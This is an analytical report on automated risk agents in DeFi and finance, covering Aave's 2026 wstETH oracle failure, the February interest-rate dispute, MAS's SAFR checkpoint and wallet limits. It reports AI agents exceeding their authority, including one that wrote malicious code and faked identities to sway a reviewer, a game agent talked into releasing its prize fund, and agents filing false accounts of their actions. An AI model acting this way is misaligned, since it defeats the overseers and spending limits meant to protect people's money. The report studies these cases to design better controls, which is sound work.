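By March, nobody had updated the pair for wstETH in more than a year. The stored rate was still about 1.1572, well below the market rate, but this didn't harm borrowers because the formula had added over a year of permitted growth. Judging by the growth allowance in force on 10 March, the cap must have been about 1.26 or higher. This was too loose, and an attacker could have exploited the gap between the cap and the market rate. The new agent was meant to close that gap by refreshing the pair regularly.

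### The update of 10 March 2026

The agent made its first change at 11:46 UTC, about two hours after the proposal took effect. Chaos Labs explained what went wrong in *Post-Mortem*, a report it posted on Aave's forum the same day. Its model had calculated that the stored rate should be about 1.2282, the correct figure for seven days earlier. This was 6.1 per cent above the old value, but the contract allowed an increase of only 3 per cent. The agent therefore raised the stored rate to 1.1919, the highest value allowed. No matching limit applied to the timestamp, which the agent set to seven days earlier.

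A week of permitted growth added only about 0.0020, so the new cap was

1.1919 + 0.0020 = 1.1939,

which was about 2.85 per cent below the market rate. In effect, the update took away more than a year of permitted growth and gave back a single step of 3 per cent. Chaos Labs later put the token's real growth at 0.06 to 0.08 per cent a week. At that pace, a rate of 1.1919 belonged to a date some 38 to 50 weeks in the past, and the contract treated it as one week old.

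A looser limit would have done less damage. With steps of 5 per cent, the stored rate would have reached 1.2151 and the cap would have been less than 1 per cent too low.

The error hurt only borrowers with very high leverage. Aave has a setting called E-Mode that lets people borrow more against a closely related asset, such as ether against wstETH. Some users deposit wstETH, borrow ether, buy more wstETH with it and repeat, in order to earn the staking rewards several times over. Suppose one of them has collateral worth 100 ether, a liquidation threshold of 95 per cent and a debt of 93 ether. Aave measures the safety of her loan by its health factor:

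health factor = collateral × threshold / debt = 100 × 0.95 / 93 = 1.02

Suppose a borrower holds wstETH worth 100 ether as collateral and owes 93 ether. Her health factor is the value of her collateral multiplied by 0.95 and divided by her debt, which gives 100 × 0.95 / 93 = 1.02. Liquidators may step in when it falls below 1. Since her debt is also in ether, a crash in the dollar price of ether would leave the ratio unchanged, and she is safe unless wstETH loses about 2.1 per cent against ether. When the cap cut the value of her collateral to 97.15 ether, her health factor fell to 97.15 × 0.95 / 93 = 0.99.

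She has only 7 ether of her own in the position, so the 2.85 per cent pricing error could cost her more than half of it. A liquidator who repaid the full 93 ether would receive collateral worth 1 per cent more than that at Aave's price. The collateral would be worth 93 × 1.01 / 0.9715, or about 96.7 ether, at the correct price. She would be left with 3.3 ether, although the market had not moved against her.

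LlamaRisk counted 47 liquidations, all within about two minutes of the update. Two Aave markets on Ethereum, Core and Prime, use the same wstETH price, so the update caused liquidations in both, 20 in one and 27 in the other. Chaos Labs had confirmed a pause of its automated updates by 13:13. The manual stewards restored the correct price at 15:54, a little over four hours after the update, but both steps came too late to prevent the liquidations.

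The model may have submitted a similar mismatch about a month earlier, before the agent was connected to Aave, according to independent reporting cited in Rekt News' *Aave*, an account by an anonymous writer. If so, anyone who had compared the submitted values with the market then would have found the fault before it could cost any money.

### Why the totals differ

Reports of the damage range from $26 million to almost $28 million, mostly because they measure different things. Chaos Labs counted 10,938 wstETH liquidated from 34 accounts. LlamaRisk counted 47 liquidations, which is consistent with 34 accounts because an account can be liquidated more than once and can borrow in both markets.

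The $26 million figure in The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) comes from Chaos Labs' report. LlamaRisk's more exact figure, $26.57 million, is the debt that liquidators repaid. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* takes its amounts from Chaos Labs' dashboard, with $21.2 million on Core and $5.7 million on Prime. Their total of $26.9 million is the value of 10,938 tokens at Aave's mistaken price of $2,462.77. At close to the correct price, LlamaRisk values the same collateral at $27.58 million and Rekt News values it at $27.78 million.

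These sums describe how much property changed hands. The borrowers' loss was far smaller, because each liquidation also cancelled a debt. Here the published totals are 499 and 512 ether and $1.03 million, which is about 498 ether at the price LlamaRisk recorded. Their parts, in ether, show where they differ:

| | Liquidators' gains (Chaos Labs) | Borrowers' losses (LlamaRisk) | Proposed refund |
|---|---|---|---|
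| Liquidators' share of the bonuses | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Aave's fee out of the bonuses | Apparently not included | 13 | 13 |
| Gain from buying collateral too cheaply | 382 | 369 | 382 |
| Published total | 499 | 498 | 512 |

The two lowest totals are almost identical by coincidence. LlamaRisk included Aave's fee of about 13 ether, but its estimate for the cheap collateral was lower by roughly the same amount. The fee was also a loss to borrowers, so 512 is the better measure of what they were owed.

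Some of the money came back through an auction refund. The transaction that changed the cap was publicly visible before it took effect, and a trader paid in an auction to have liquidations placed directly behind it in the same block. Under the auction's rules, 90 per cent of that payment went to the sender of the original transaction, Chainlink's automation service. Chainlink agreed to pass this refund of roughly 141 ether on to the DAO, bringing the total, including the fee, to about 155 ether.

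On 11 March TokenLogic, a firm that manages the DAO's finances, proposed to refund 512.19 ether, at a net cost to the treasury of 357.56 ether. Chaos Labs had put the treasury's share at no more than 345 ether, evidently because it started from 499 rather than 512.19. Delegates began to argue within hours about whether the treasury or the firm that ran the model should be liable for the cost.

### Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk on the cause

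In a reply to questions that followed its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the model's operator but described the failure as a narrow edge case. Its systems had made thousands of parameter updates without incident, and CAPO had worked for about two years. A 6.1 per cent gap could arise only because the stored rate was so old. With regular updates, each change would have been less than a tenth of 1 per cent, and the 3 per cent limit would never have mattered.

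In its *Post-Mortem* reply, LlamaRisk called the failure deterministic and reproducible. The contract's limit was fixed and public, and the model was supposed to produce values that worked within it. A simulation before execution would have found the problem. In a simulation, the operator applies the proposed change to a copy of the blockchain's current state and reads the resulting price, which here would have been 2.85 per cent lower than before. Even without a simulation, someone could have compared the new cap of 1.1939 with the market rate of 1.2285.

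LlamaRisk had an interest in this argument, since it was asking for the power to co-sign changes and worked for the same client, but its main claim matches the public numbers. Both firms may be right about how rare the situation was, but that is a poor defence of the first update. The proposal had justified the agent on the grounds that parameters left alone for long periods stop matching market conditions. The agent was built to correct a badly outdated stored rate, so that condition should have been tested first. The thousands of earlier updates came from other parts of the system and were weak evidence about an agent that had never made a change.

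Some forum members suggested a rule that would pause liquidations whenever the cap pushes the price down. Chaos Labs objected that the cap must be able to fall below the market rate, because that is how it rejects a manipulated price. This is a fair objection to a permanent rule, but a weaker one to a check made only when the settings are updated. The contract could refuse any update that would by itself lower the price, and keep the old cap. An attacker might then block an update by inflating the market rate at the right moment, so a person would have to review each refusal.

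LlamaRisk also proposed that, before token holders approve any new agent, reviewers ask what would happen if it sent the most extreme values its limits permit. This test is useful because it requires no knowledge of the model, which may be secret, and doesn't assume that the model works. For the wstETH cap, the worst case was considerably worse than what happened. If the agent had moved the timestamp in the same way but left the stored rate at 1.1572, the cap would have been about 1.159, or 5.6 per cent below the market. If the contract also accepts reductions of 3 per cent, the cap could have been 8.5 per cent below the market. The borrower with a debt of 93 ether would then have had collateral worth 91.5 ether on Aave's books, and a liquidator could have taken all of it.

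Reviewers who did this exercise would have seen that the limit applied to only one of the two numbers in the formula, when it should have applied to the resulting price, which borrowers depended on. A rule that no update may move the reported price by more than, say, 0.2 per cent would have covered both numbers and any others added later.

A person could also have easily approved these changes. With 14 tokens and at most one change to each every three days, there would be fewer than five changes a day, which would take less than an hour at ten minutes each. A day's delay would hardly have mattered for a rate that grows by less than 0.1 per cent a week. Aave nevertheless handled this routine change at a speed suited to emergencies. According to Rekt News, the agent carried it out one block after the model submitted it, or about 12 seconds on Ethereum.

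Chaos Labs announced several fixes. Its model would choose a timestamp to match the rate the contract could accept, and would check that every proposed cap was at least the current rate plus a margin for growth. If the gap was too wide to close in a few automatic steps, people would make the change. The firm was also talking with BGD Labs about adding further checks to the contract. Both companies left Aave within a month.

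### The February dispute over interest rates

Other changes cannot wait a day. When borrowers have taken nearly all the ether in a pool, depositors cannot withdraw until somebody repays, so Aave raises the interest rate sharply once the share on loan passes a target. The parameter slope2 sets how steeply the rate rises past that target, and a smaller parameter, slope1, sets the gentler rise before it. When all the ether is on loan, its rate is slope1 plus slope2.

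Chaos Labs ran a model that adjusted slope2 automatically. Under the design that the DAO approved, slope2 would grow for as long as the pool stayed above its target:

new slope2 = old slope2 × exp(k × overshoot × time)

The overshoot is the amount by which lending exceeds the target, as a share of the distance from the target to 100 per cent. The constant k determines how fast the rate responds. When lending was below the target, slope2 would shrink again, down to a fixed minimum. For ether on Ethereum, slope2 had been a constant 20 per cent, and the model started it at 8 per cent.

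The first serious test came in February 2026. LlamaRisk's *Retro* compares the published design with the changes recorded on the blockchain and finds that they differ. On 6 February the share of ether on loan passed the 92 per cent target. Six hours later, with the share at 95.4 per cent, the model cut slope2 from 8 to 6.5 per cent and did not raise it again for 14 hours. Slope2 peaked at 9.75 per cent, then fell and stayed below 8 per cent for 125 hours. During that period one holder withdrew about $139 million of ether, and the share on loan reached 99.85 per cent. At that point the highest rate the curve could produce was 9.18 per cent (2.45 + 6.73), compared with 22.45 per cent under the old constant, and the model took 43 hours to respond.

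Chaos Labs rejected the criticism in the same thread. It said that 8 per cent was a starting value and had never been an enforced minimum. It had lowered slope2 deliberately, because staking yields were falling and people who wanted to stake ether faced a queue of more than 60 days. A sudden jump in rates could have forced leveraged borrowers to sell all at once. It attributed the long periods without a change to the limits on updates and to a threshold below which the model made no change. The firm pointed out that the pool had lost over 600,000 ether of deposits without bad debt or a disorderly rush to repay.

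The documents support LlamaRisk on the minimum. The proposal that the DAO approved described slope2 as always within predefined limits, and according to the follow-up post, the model would begin at the minimum for each market. Lowering the minimum may still have been good judgement, but token holders had voted for a formula, and Chaos Labs was now defending a discretionary decision. The firm's actions elsewhere are also hard to reconcile with its case for low rates. In mid-February Chaos Labs (2026) proposed raising slope2 for ether by hand from 8 to 14 per cent on Plasma, a network where the model did not run, with the stated aim of approximating what the model would do under similar stress. On Ethereum, under real stress, the model had not set slope2 above 9.75 per cent.

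Higher rates might have brought ether back sooner, or they might have caused the forced selling that Chaos Labs feared. A single episode isn't enough evidence to tell which.

The model's slow response must have come mainly from its own settings, which nobody outside the firm could see. LlamaRisk suspected that Aave's limits on each change had slowed it down, but the model never reached the size limit during the first squeeze. Aave allowed increases of 4 points every eight hours, and the model's two increases were 1.86 and 1.39 points. The eight-hour interval between changes is also too short to explain a delay of 43 hours.

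A month later the maintenance proposal cut the limit on each change for ether to 1.5 percentage points. A move from 6.5 to 20 per cent would now take nine steps and at least 64 hours, compared with four steps and 24 hours before. The tighter limit reduces the harm a faulty model can do, but in a squeeze like February's it would also delay a good model's changes by nearly two days. An outer range like Sky's would have been more helpful. If the contract had set a minimum of 8 per cent, it would have rejected the cut to 6.5, and Chaos Labs would have had to ask the token holders for a lower minimum and explain why.

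Chaos Labs promised timely notice of future changes to the model's settings. Another forum member replied that it should still give an account of the episode, with exact times, the settings in use and a reason for each departure from the design.

### Auto.gov, a governor trained in simulation

A model that learns its own policy would be even harder to check against a specification than Chaos Labs' slope2 model, which had a published formula. In *Auto.gov*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2023) built one for a simulated protocol, which they believed was the first attempt to combine AI with the security and economics of DeFi. They complained that people changed parameters too slowly, and cited a January 2021 proposal to raise one liquidation threshold on Aave, which the forum discussed for three weeks and then rejected. Parameters often stayed the same for long periods while prices and trading volumes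 changed a great deal.

The simulation has three lending pools, for ether, a dollar stablecoin and an arbitrary third token, and a single user who represents the whole market. At each step the software raises, lowers or keeps a pool's borrowing limit. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually learns to choose those that lead to higher rewards. Xu and colleagues used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action. They trained it with and without price-oracle attacks, which inflate the price of collateral.

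The reward is the change in the protocol's net position:

net position = available funds + loans owed to the pool − deposits owed to users − bad debts

Xu and colleagues report that, after 20 minutes of training on a laptop, the software outperformed the benchmark strategies at limiting damage from attacks and making a profit. These results come from a market with one simulated user, whose reactions the researchers wrote. They show that the method can learn a policy in that setting, but they are little evidence of how it would perform in a market with thousands of borrowers and professional liquidators.

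Xu and colleagues left the liquidation bonus out of the Auto.gov reward because it only moves money from the borrower to the liquidator and does not directly affect the protocol's net position. The Aave failure consisted almost entirely of such transfers. Borrowers lost 512 ether, the protocol had no bad debt, and Aave collected 13 ether in fees. Under the Auto.gov reward, 10 March would have counted as a slightly profitable day before any refunds. Training on this reward would penalize wrongful liquidations only to the extent that they made users less willing to borrow later.

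### Who makes the changes now

The teams around Aave's automated system changed almost completely in the spring of 2026. BGD Labs left on 1 April. Chaos Labs announced its departure a few days later, citing a fundamental disagreement over how to manage risk, as yyctrader reported in *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding*. In its transition plan, Chaos Labs proposed switching off its models for caps, interest rates and certain token prices and having manual stewards manage the parameters.

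LlamaRisk took over the work. Its *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) reports that Chaos Labs' models published nothing after 8 April, and that the firm planned to ask the DAO to remove their access to Aave's contracts. Manual changes need signatures from both keys of a two-key multisig. BGD Labs and Chaos Labs used to hold the keys, and now LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, which develops the protocol, hold them. LlamaRisk recommends each change, and Aave Labs does the technical and security review.

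After the March failure, LlamaRisk asked to be an independent check on the firm that proposed the changes. LlamaRisk now proposes the changes itself, and they are checked by a developer whose speciality is code rather than financial risk. Either party can block a change by refusing to sign. When a forum member asked what would happen if the two disagreed on a critical change, LlamaRisk answered that the two-key arrangement was the same as before and described each side's role, but gave no procedure for resolving a deadlock.

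LlamaRisk planned to do everything by hand only until it could replace Chaos Labs' models with its own, on infrastructure supplied by Chainlink. The DAO would control the code, and Aave Labs and other trusted partners could inspect it. This would remove much of the secrecy that had made the February dispute so hard to resolve. The firm also said it would need a substantially larger budget.

Limited changes without a full vote have continued in the meantime. TokenLogic's *WETH Interest Rate Adjustment* (26 August 2026) recommended lowering slope1 for ether on three networks through the risk stewards, after a written analysis of staking yields and loan demand. Blockworks' *Aave Token Transparency Filing*, which covers events up to October 2026, names LlamaRisk as the DAO's risk firm and describes service providers making day-to-day changes through steward contracts with fixed bounds.

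LlamaRisk now has to update the stored exchange rates in the price caps by hand, which brings back the problem that the March agent was supposed to solve. The manual stewards could update these rates before March too, but the rate for wstETH still went more than a year without an update.

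## AI agents that hold or move money

Aave's token holders could limit the size of each change in advance because they knew which numbers the software would adjust. An AI agent chooses its own actions, so a firm that lets one make payments also needs to check each action the agent proposes before any money moves.

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for such a check, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

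Firms don't have to follow SAFR. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that it isn't regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate future guidance. Fintech News Singapore reports that the MAS chairman, Gan Kim Yong, made no commitment when asked whether it could become mandatory. MAS is finalising separate guidelines on AI risk that will cover agents, but these set out principles and leave the technical rules to firms.

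### One payment from proposal to log

Suppose an importer's AI agent pays suppliers from the company's bank account. It reads an $18,000 invoice from a packaging supplier and decides to pay it. Under SAFR, before the request goes to the payment system, the agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here the envelope would contain the payment details, the due date, the invoice and a delivery note. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four components that then handle the envelope.

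The first is agent identity. The system compares the agent with its entry in a register before checking anything else, which stops an unknown program from posing as the importer's agent. This check doesn't help if somebody has misled the real agent with a forged invoice, because the request still comes from the registered agent.

Next, the system looks up the rules for this payment in the controls repository. These may come from company policy, financial regulation, the terms of a product or the customer's own instructions. Some are simple checks that always give the same answer, such as whether a payment is below $25,000. Others concern the quality of the agent's evidence and are often probabilistic, as Boksic (2026) points out in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*. For example, checking that the delivery note matches the invoice may need its own model, which can also be wrong. Boksic writes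 for a company that sells monitoring software, but he quotes the white paper at length.

The disposition engine then applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes. If the agent may pay approved suppliers up to $25,000 at a time and $60,000 a day, the results might look like this:

| Proposed payment | What the checks find | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 to the packaging supplier, after $30,000 of other payments that day | Nothing wrong | Auto-execute |
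| The same payment, from a supplier that normally bills about $12,000 | Within every limit, but unusual | Observe: execute and flag for review |
| $18,000 to the packaging supplier, after $45,000 of other payments that day | The day's total would reach $63,000 | Escalate: pause until a person approves |
| $18,000 to a crypto exchange | Outside the agent's permission | Deny |

According to Boksic, five factors determine how strict the engine should be: reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty. They largely match the criteria for classing a decision as critical. A new deployment won't have the data needed to judge novelty, since the engine can detect an unusual bill only if it has data on what the supplier normally charges.

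Firms could misuse "observe" more easily than any other outcome. It suits a payment that the bank can still recall, or a series of small oddities that matter only in combination. With a blockchain transfer, a reviewer sees the flag only after the money is gone. A firm with an overworked review team might still be tempted to move payments from "escalate" to "observe", because this shortens the queue and nothing appears to go wrong until there is a loss.

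According to the white paper, escalation in many firms is only an email or a flag on a dashboard, with no deadline and no record for auditors. A deadline helps only if the firm has also decided what happens when it passes. A request to pay a supplier's invoice should lapse, since the worst result is a late fee. The choice is harder for a demand for more collateral, because the firm may lose its whole position if nobody answers in time.

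The last component is the audit log, which accepts new entries but reveals any attempt to change old ones. For each decision, it stores the envelope, the customer's mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the time each stage took. But the envelope contains the agent's own account of what it did. According to the white paper, an attacker could make an agent submit a false but internally consistent account, which the log would preserve. Boksic, whose company sells independent records of the requests agents actually send, recommends comparing each envelope with such a record. This is sound advice despite his commercial interest.

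This also affects how a firm should install SAFR. Fintech News Singapore describes two ways. In a native integration, the agent itself writes the record before each action. In the gateway model, a separate program intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway can record the true amount and recipient, but it may not have the agent's reason for the payment. It also covers only the requests that pass through it, so the agent must not have a password or key that works without it. A bank could reasonably use both and refuse any payment where the two records differ.

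### Limits that the agent cannot change

A firm can put a rule, such as a spending limit of $500 a day, in an agent's instructions, or it can have the bank or wallet refuse any payment that would exceed the limit. The instruction works only if the model follows it every time.

A game called Freysa showed how that can end. In November 2024 its makers gave an agent control of a prize fund and told it never to release the money. Players paid to send it messages, and on the 482nd attempt one of them persuaded it to hand over about $47,000. If an instruction holds 99.5 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in 482 attempts is

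1 − 0.995⁴⁸² ≈ 91 per cent.

A missing check can cause harm even when nobody attacks the agent. The SC Media commentary *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system did not check who could cancel a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and could not restore it. The column compares this with a brokerage that enforces its order limit on the customer's screen but not on the server. An agent that sends orders directly to the server will bypass the limit.

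Four common controls work outside the model if somebody sets them up properly:

| Control | Who can enforce it | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The bank's server or the wallet's smart contract | Wrong payments below the limit |
| Approved-recipient list | The same | A wrong amount to an approved recipient |
| Expiring key | The server or contract that checks the signature | Any permitted action before the key expires |
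| Signed user mandate | A bank, card network or merchant that compares the purchase with it | A bad purchase that fits a vague mandate |

An ordinary blockchain account has one private key, and whoever holds it can move everything in the account. If an agent's software contains both the key and a $500 limit, a thief who copies the key can ignore the limit. A smart-contract wallet solves this by enforcing the limit in the contract. The owner gives the agent a weaker key, which the contract accepts only for certain actions and only until a set date. If the limit is $500 a day and the key expires in seven days, a thief who copies it can take at most $3,500. Without an expiry date, the thief could keep taking $500 a day until someone noticed or the wallet was empty.

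Like the payroll list mentioned earlier, a recipient list gives no protection if the agent can add names to it. Companies have also long had different people request, approve and execute a payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* warns that an agent with access to the systems for all three steps undoes that separation, and recommends tying each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account so that the agent can't change the payment afterwards.

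A signed mandate is a digital statement of what the user has authorised, such as a ride to the airport today for no more than $60. The user's signature lets others confirm that nobody has altered it. The white paper discusses such mandates in connection with the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents. It is easy to check a purchase against a price limit and a date, but not against "Book me something reasonable", so a mandate with those words mainly serves as evidence in a later dispute. Even a precise mandate can't stop a payment unless somebody with the power to refuse the payment reads it.

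### Aria and the card payments

Gauntlet, a risk-management firm, runs vaults, which pool depositors' money and lend it through DeFi protocols. *Building Risk-Aware AI Agents for Vault Curation* (He and Chitra, 2026), published on the firm's blog, describes Aria, an in-house agent that Gauntlet began using in the first quarter of 2026. Gauntlet manages risk on more than $1.5 billion of deposits, but Aria does not move that money by itself. It sorts alerts about prices and loans near liquidation, posts its analysis, and writes and reviews code. One or two people must approve any change it makes to a live system.

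Gauntlet built its own software around the model because it did not want approvals and logs to depend on another company's infrastructure. The signing keys stay in an enclave, a protected part of a computer, and never appear in the text that the model reads. This means nobody can trick an agent into revealing them, although the agent may still be able to request a signature on a bad transaction.

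He and Chitra give several reasons for keeping people in charge. Models trained on calm markets fail when conditions change suddenly. Some collateral depends on legal documents that no blockchain records. A firm also can't experiment freely when an error costs depositors their savings. They add that no single actor should be able to move capital, and that Gauntlet therefore requires multiple signers for every consequential action. This is hard to reconcile with the "one to two" approvals mentioned elsewhere in the same post. If some changes need only one approval, a single careless reviewer is the only human check before the agent's change reaches a live system. The post doesn't explain which changes need two.

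Since its launch, Aria has sorted more than 450 alerts and reviewed over 200 proposed code changes, and Gauntlet has merged 61 code changes after human approval. These counts of work done would be more informative if Gauntlet also reported how many serious alerts Aria had dismissed, or how much of its code the reviewers had to correct.

Gauntlet plans to give agents limited powers on the blockchain through Aera, its vault system. The vault's owner lists the permitted actions, down to individual function calls, and the contract stores a Merkle root, a short fingerprint of the whole list. To act, an agent has to prove that its action is on the list. According to Gauntlet's documentation, a transaction that breaks a risk limit fails as a whole, so there is no delay between detection and enforcement. This is a much stronger control than instructing the agent what to do, but the owner can still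 put too much on the list, and a permitted trade can be a bad one.

Payment companies have gone further in that their agents have completed real purchases. On 4 March 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced its first live agent payment in Singapore, with the banks DBS and UOB. An agent booked a ride to Changi Airport from the company hoppa. Santander and Mastercard announced a similar live payment in Europe that month, also a controlled test.

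A single successful payment shows that the parts can work together, but it is almost no evidence of reliability. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success in one attempt is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. To show that fewer than one payment in a hundred fails, a bank would need about 300 successful payments in a row.

Other firms are at a similar stage. The SAFR white paper includes examples from Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Manulife. In payments and treasury work, agents execute routine transactions within fixed mandates, while in wealth management they review documents and write assessments. In the United States, Fiserv, which supplies software to banks, launched a system for running and controlling agents in May. PYMNTS reported in August that six banks had helped build it and two institutions were testing it. An International Monetary Fund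 paper, which Payment Expert (2026) covered in April, also described the use of agents in payments as experimental.

The amount of money an agent oversees is a poor guide to its authority. Aria oversees $1.5 billion but can't send any of it on its own, while the agent in Singapore made a payment itself, for a taxi ride.

### Tests of routine competence

Good limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't make it good at the job. The best-known test of this is in *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a paper from the Bank of Canada and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

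Banks send each other large sums through real-time gross settlement systems, where each payment settles individually and the sender must have the money at that moment. A cash manager who pays everything at once may have nothing left for an urgent payment, but delaying payments too long keeps other banks waiting.

Suppose a bank has $50 million available and two ordinary payments waiting, of $8 million and $12 million. There is a 20 per cent chance that an urgent $40 million payment will arrive within the hour, and running short would cost $5,000. If the manager sends both payments, $30 million remains and the expected cost of a shortfall is $1,000. If she sends only the $8 million payment, the remaining $42 million is enough to cover the urgent one. Delaying the $12 million payment for an hour might cost $120, so she should delay it.

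Aldasoro and Desai gave cash-management problems to one of ChatGPT's reasoning models, a language model that works through a problem before it answers. They simulated sudden cash shortages and payments with competing priorities to test whether the model would keep a reserve, change the order of payments when money was tight, and balance speed against the use of cash. It had no special training for the task, yet its recommendations closely matched the practices of prudent cash managers, preserving cash while keeping delays short.

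This is encouraging evidence about the model's judgement when researchers describe the situation well in a prompt, but the model only made recommendations. A working agent would have to collect the balances itself, notice when one was out of date, and send the payment correctly. It might also receive a message from someone trying to make it err. Aldasoro and Desai describe the agent's role as assisting cash management, and their results fit that role better than that of an agent with its own access to the payment system.

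Later tests have focused more on whether agents stay within their authority. SC Media's column reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 evaluation runs of agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. At least 103 of the runs involved no unauthorised action, and the evaluators meant to stress the agents, so the rate in ordinary payment work may be quite different. The malicious code case is still a bad sign for any design that relies on one reviewer who gets all her information from the agent.

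None of this work measures how often an agent makes a wrong payment in normal use, so a firm setting an approval threshold has to estimate the error rate from its own trials. In a sensible trial, the agent would prepare payments for a few months while people continued to make the actual ones, and the firm would then count how often the two differed.

### Losses from agents' wallets

The publicly reported losses so far have come from small crypto projects that gave an agent a wallet and few limits. AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets on the social network X, could send tokens from a wallet. In March 2025 the wallet lost 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The agent's maintainer said an intruder had gained access to the dashboard that controlled it, and that nobody had manipulated the model. Anyone with access to the dashboard could order a payment of that size without a second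 person's approval, and there was no separate limit on transfers to prevent it.

Another agent with a wallet and an X account, Lobstar Wilde, lost more in February 2026, although nobody attacked it. It tried to send a stranger a few dollars' worth of a token and sent its entire holding instead. A post on its account put the loss at about a quarter of a million dollars, although the token traded so thinly that a quick sale would have brought in much less. The agent controlled everything in the wallet and had no limit on how much it could give away.

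A better model might have avoided the second loss, but it would have made no difference to the first. A wallet limit of $500 a day would have reduced each loss to $500. It would also have barely inconvenienced the owners, since neither agent had an obvious need to make large payments to strangers.

These two cases can't show how often agents lose money. Both happened on public blockchains and involved agents with an audience, so people noticed at once, but a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier has no reason to announce it.

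### Exposure that builds up over many steps

A spending limit restricts only the money that leaves an account, so an agent that borrows or trades can take on risk far above its limit without paying anyone. Paul Boots of Dubai's virtual-assets regulator has argued that limits on single transactions can miss exposure that builds up over a series of them.

Suppose an agent has $50,000 of ether, and its wallet refuses any transaction above $50,000. As in the earlier ether loan, the agent can borrow up to 75 per cent of its ether's value and faces liquidation if the debt reaches 80 per cent. It borrows against its ether, buys more with the loan and repeats, much as the wstETH borrowers did.

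| Loans taken | Latest loan | Total ether held | Total debt | Price fall that triggers liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $50,000 | $0 | None |
| 1 | $37,500 | $87,500 | $37,500 | 46% |
| 2 | $28,125 | $115,625 | $65,625 | 29% |
| 3 | $21,094 | $136,719 | $86,719 | 21% |
| 4 | $15,820 | $152,539 | $102,539 | 16% |

Each loan is smaller than the one before, so a limit that allows the first allows the rest. After four loans, a 10 per cent fall in the price of ether costs about $15,250 instead of $5,000, and a 16 per cent fall puts the collateral at risk. A list of approved recipients doesn't prevent this, because the agent deals only with a lending protocol and an exchange that its owner has approved. A cumulative limit on payments to other people doesn't prevent it either, because the ether and the debt stay in the agent's name.

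To catch this, the wallet or checkpoint has to calculate the position that would result from each transaction. A rule that total debt may never exceed $25,000 would have blocked the first loan. SAFR could include such a rule, since its repository of controls includes exposure limits. The calculation is simple with one lending protocol, but with positions in six protocols on three blockchains, the checkpoint needs current data from all of them. He and Chitra list modelling interactions between protocols among the problems Gauntlet has yet to solve.

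An agent can also exceed a correctly set limit if it proposes several payments at almost the same moment. Suppose it has $20,000 left of its daily allowance and proposes two payments of $18,000. If the system checks both before it executes either, each passes, and the agent spends $36,000. The system can prevent this by reserving the money as soon as it approves the first payment and releasing it if the payment fails.

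Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026) argue that banks' usual methods for testing models don't suit agents, because those methods assume a stable relation between input and output. An agent's result depends on the steps it takes, and many serious failures occur in the process, such as a skipped approval or a breach of privacy. They propose dividing an agent's work into bounded capabilities, each with its own authority, constraints and required evidence. In the importer's case, reading an invoice and preparing a payment would be separate capabilities. Testers could then require proof that the agent had read the invoice before preparing the payment, which would catch an agent that prepared the right payment without opening the invoice.

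Even a complete record of one agent's exposure doesn't show the exposure of other agents. The IMF paper warned that agents with similar models and signals might act in unison, according to Payment Expert. If 200 companies' agents read the same bad news about a bank and each withdraws $5 million within an hour, the bank loses $1 billion of deposits. Each withdrawal could be within its company's limits, and only the bank or its supervisor could see the total.

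## Human approval and signatures on transactions

When a system such as SAFR escalates a payment, it holds the money until a person approves the payment. This step is only useful if the approval establishes who gave it and exactly what they approved, and if the system then carries out only that action. In the thefts from the crypto exchanges Bybit in February 2025 (about $1.5 billion) and Drift in April 2026 (about $295 million), the required number of people signed and every signature was valid. The thieves deceived the signers and did not need an AI system to make an error.

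### What an approval has to pin down

Suppose a clerk at an importer requests a payment of $48,000 to a supplier. The finance manager replies "approved" by email, and the treasurer releases the money at the bank. Because three people hold the rights to propose, approve and execute, a dishonest clerk can't simply pay himself. But the manager's one-word reply leaves a lot open:

| What the approval leaves out | What somebody could do afterwards |
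|---|---|
| Amount | Raise the payment to $84,000 |
| Recipient | Pay a different company |
| Account | Keep the supplier's name and replace its account number |
| Number of uses | Pay the same invoice twice |
| Expiry date | Use the approval months later |

Of the amount, recipient and account number, the account number is the easiest to overlook. Many companies keep it in a supplier file, separate from the invoice, so anyone who can edit the file can redirect a payment that the manager has already approved. To prevent this, the payment system has to compare all three with the approved record and refuse the payment if any of them differs. If a supplier really has changed banks, the payment then needs a new approval, which is a minor inconvenience.

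On a blockchain, an approval is usually a digital signature, which lets software check automatically that a transaction is the one the signer approved. The signer's device combines her private key with the transaction's data to produce a signature that anyone can check. If somebody later changes the amount by even a cent, the check fails. A serial number in the data prevents anyone from using the signature twice.

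A signature proves that a particular key signed particular data, but not that the key's owner was holding the device or understood the data.

### A multisig transaction from proposal to execution

Bybit kept its ether in a multisig that used Safe, a popular wallet program. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain how such a wallet makes a payment:

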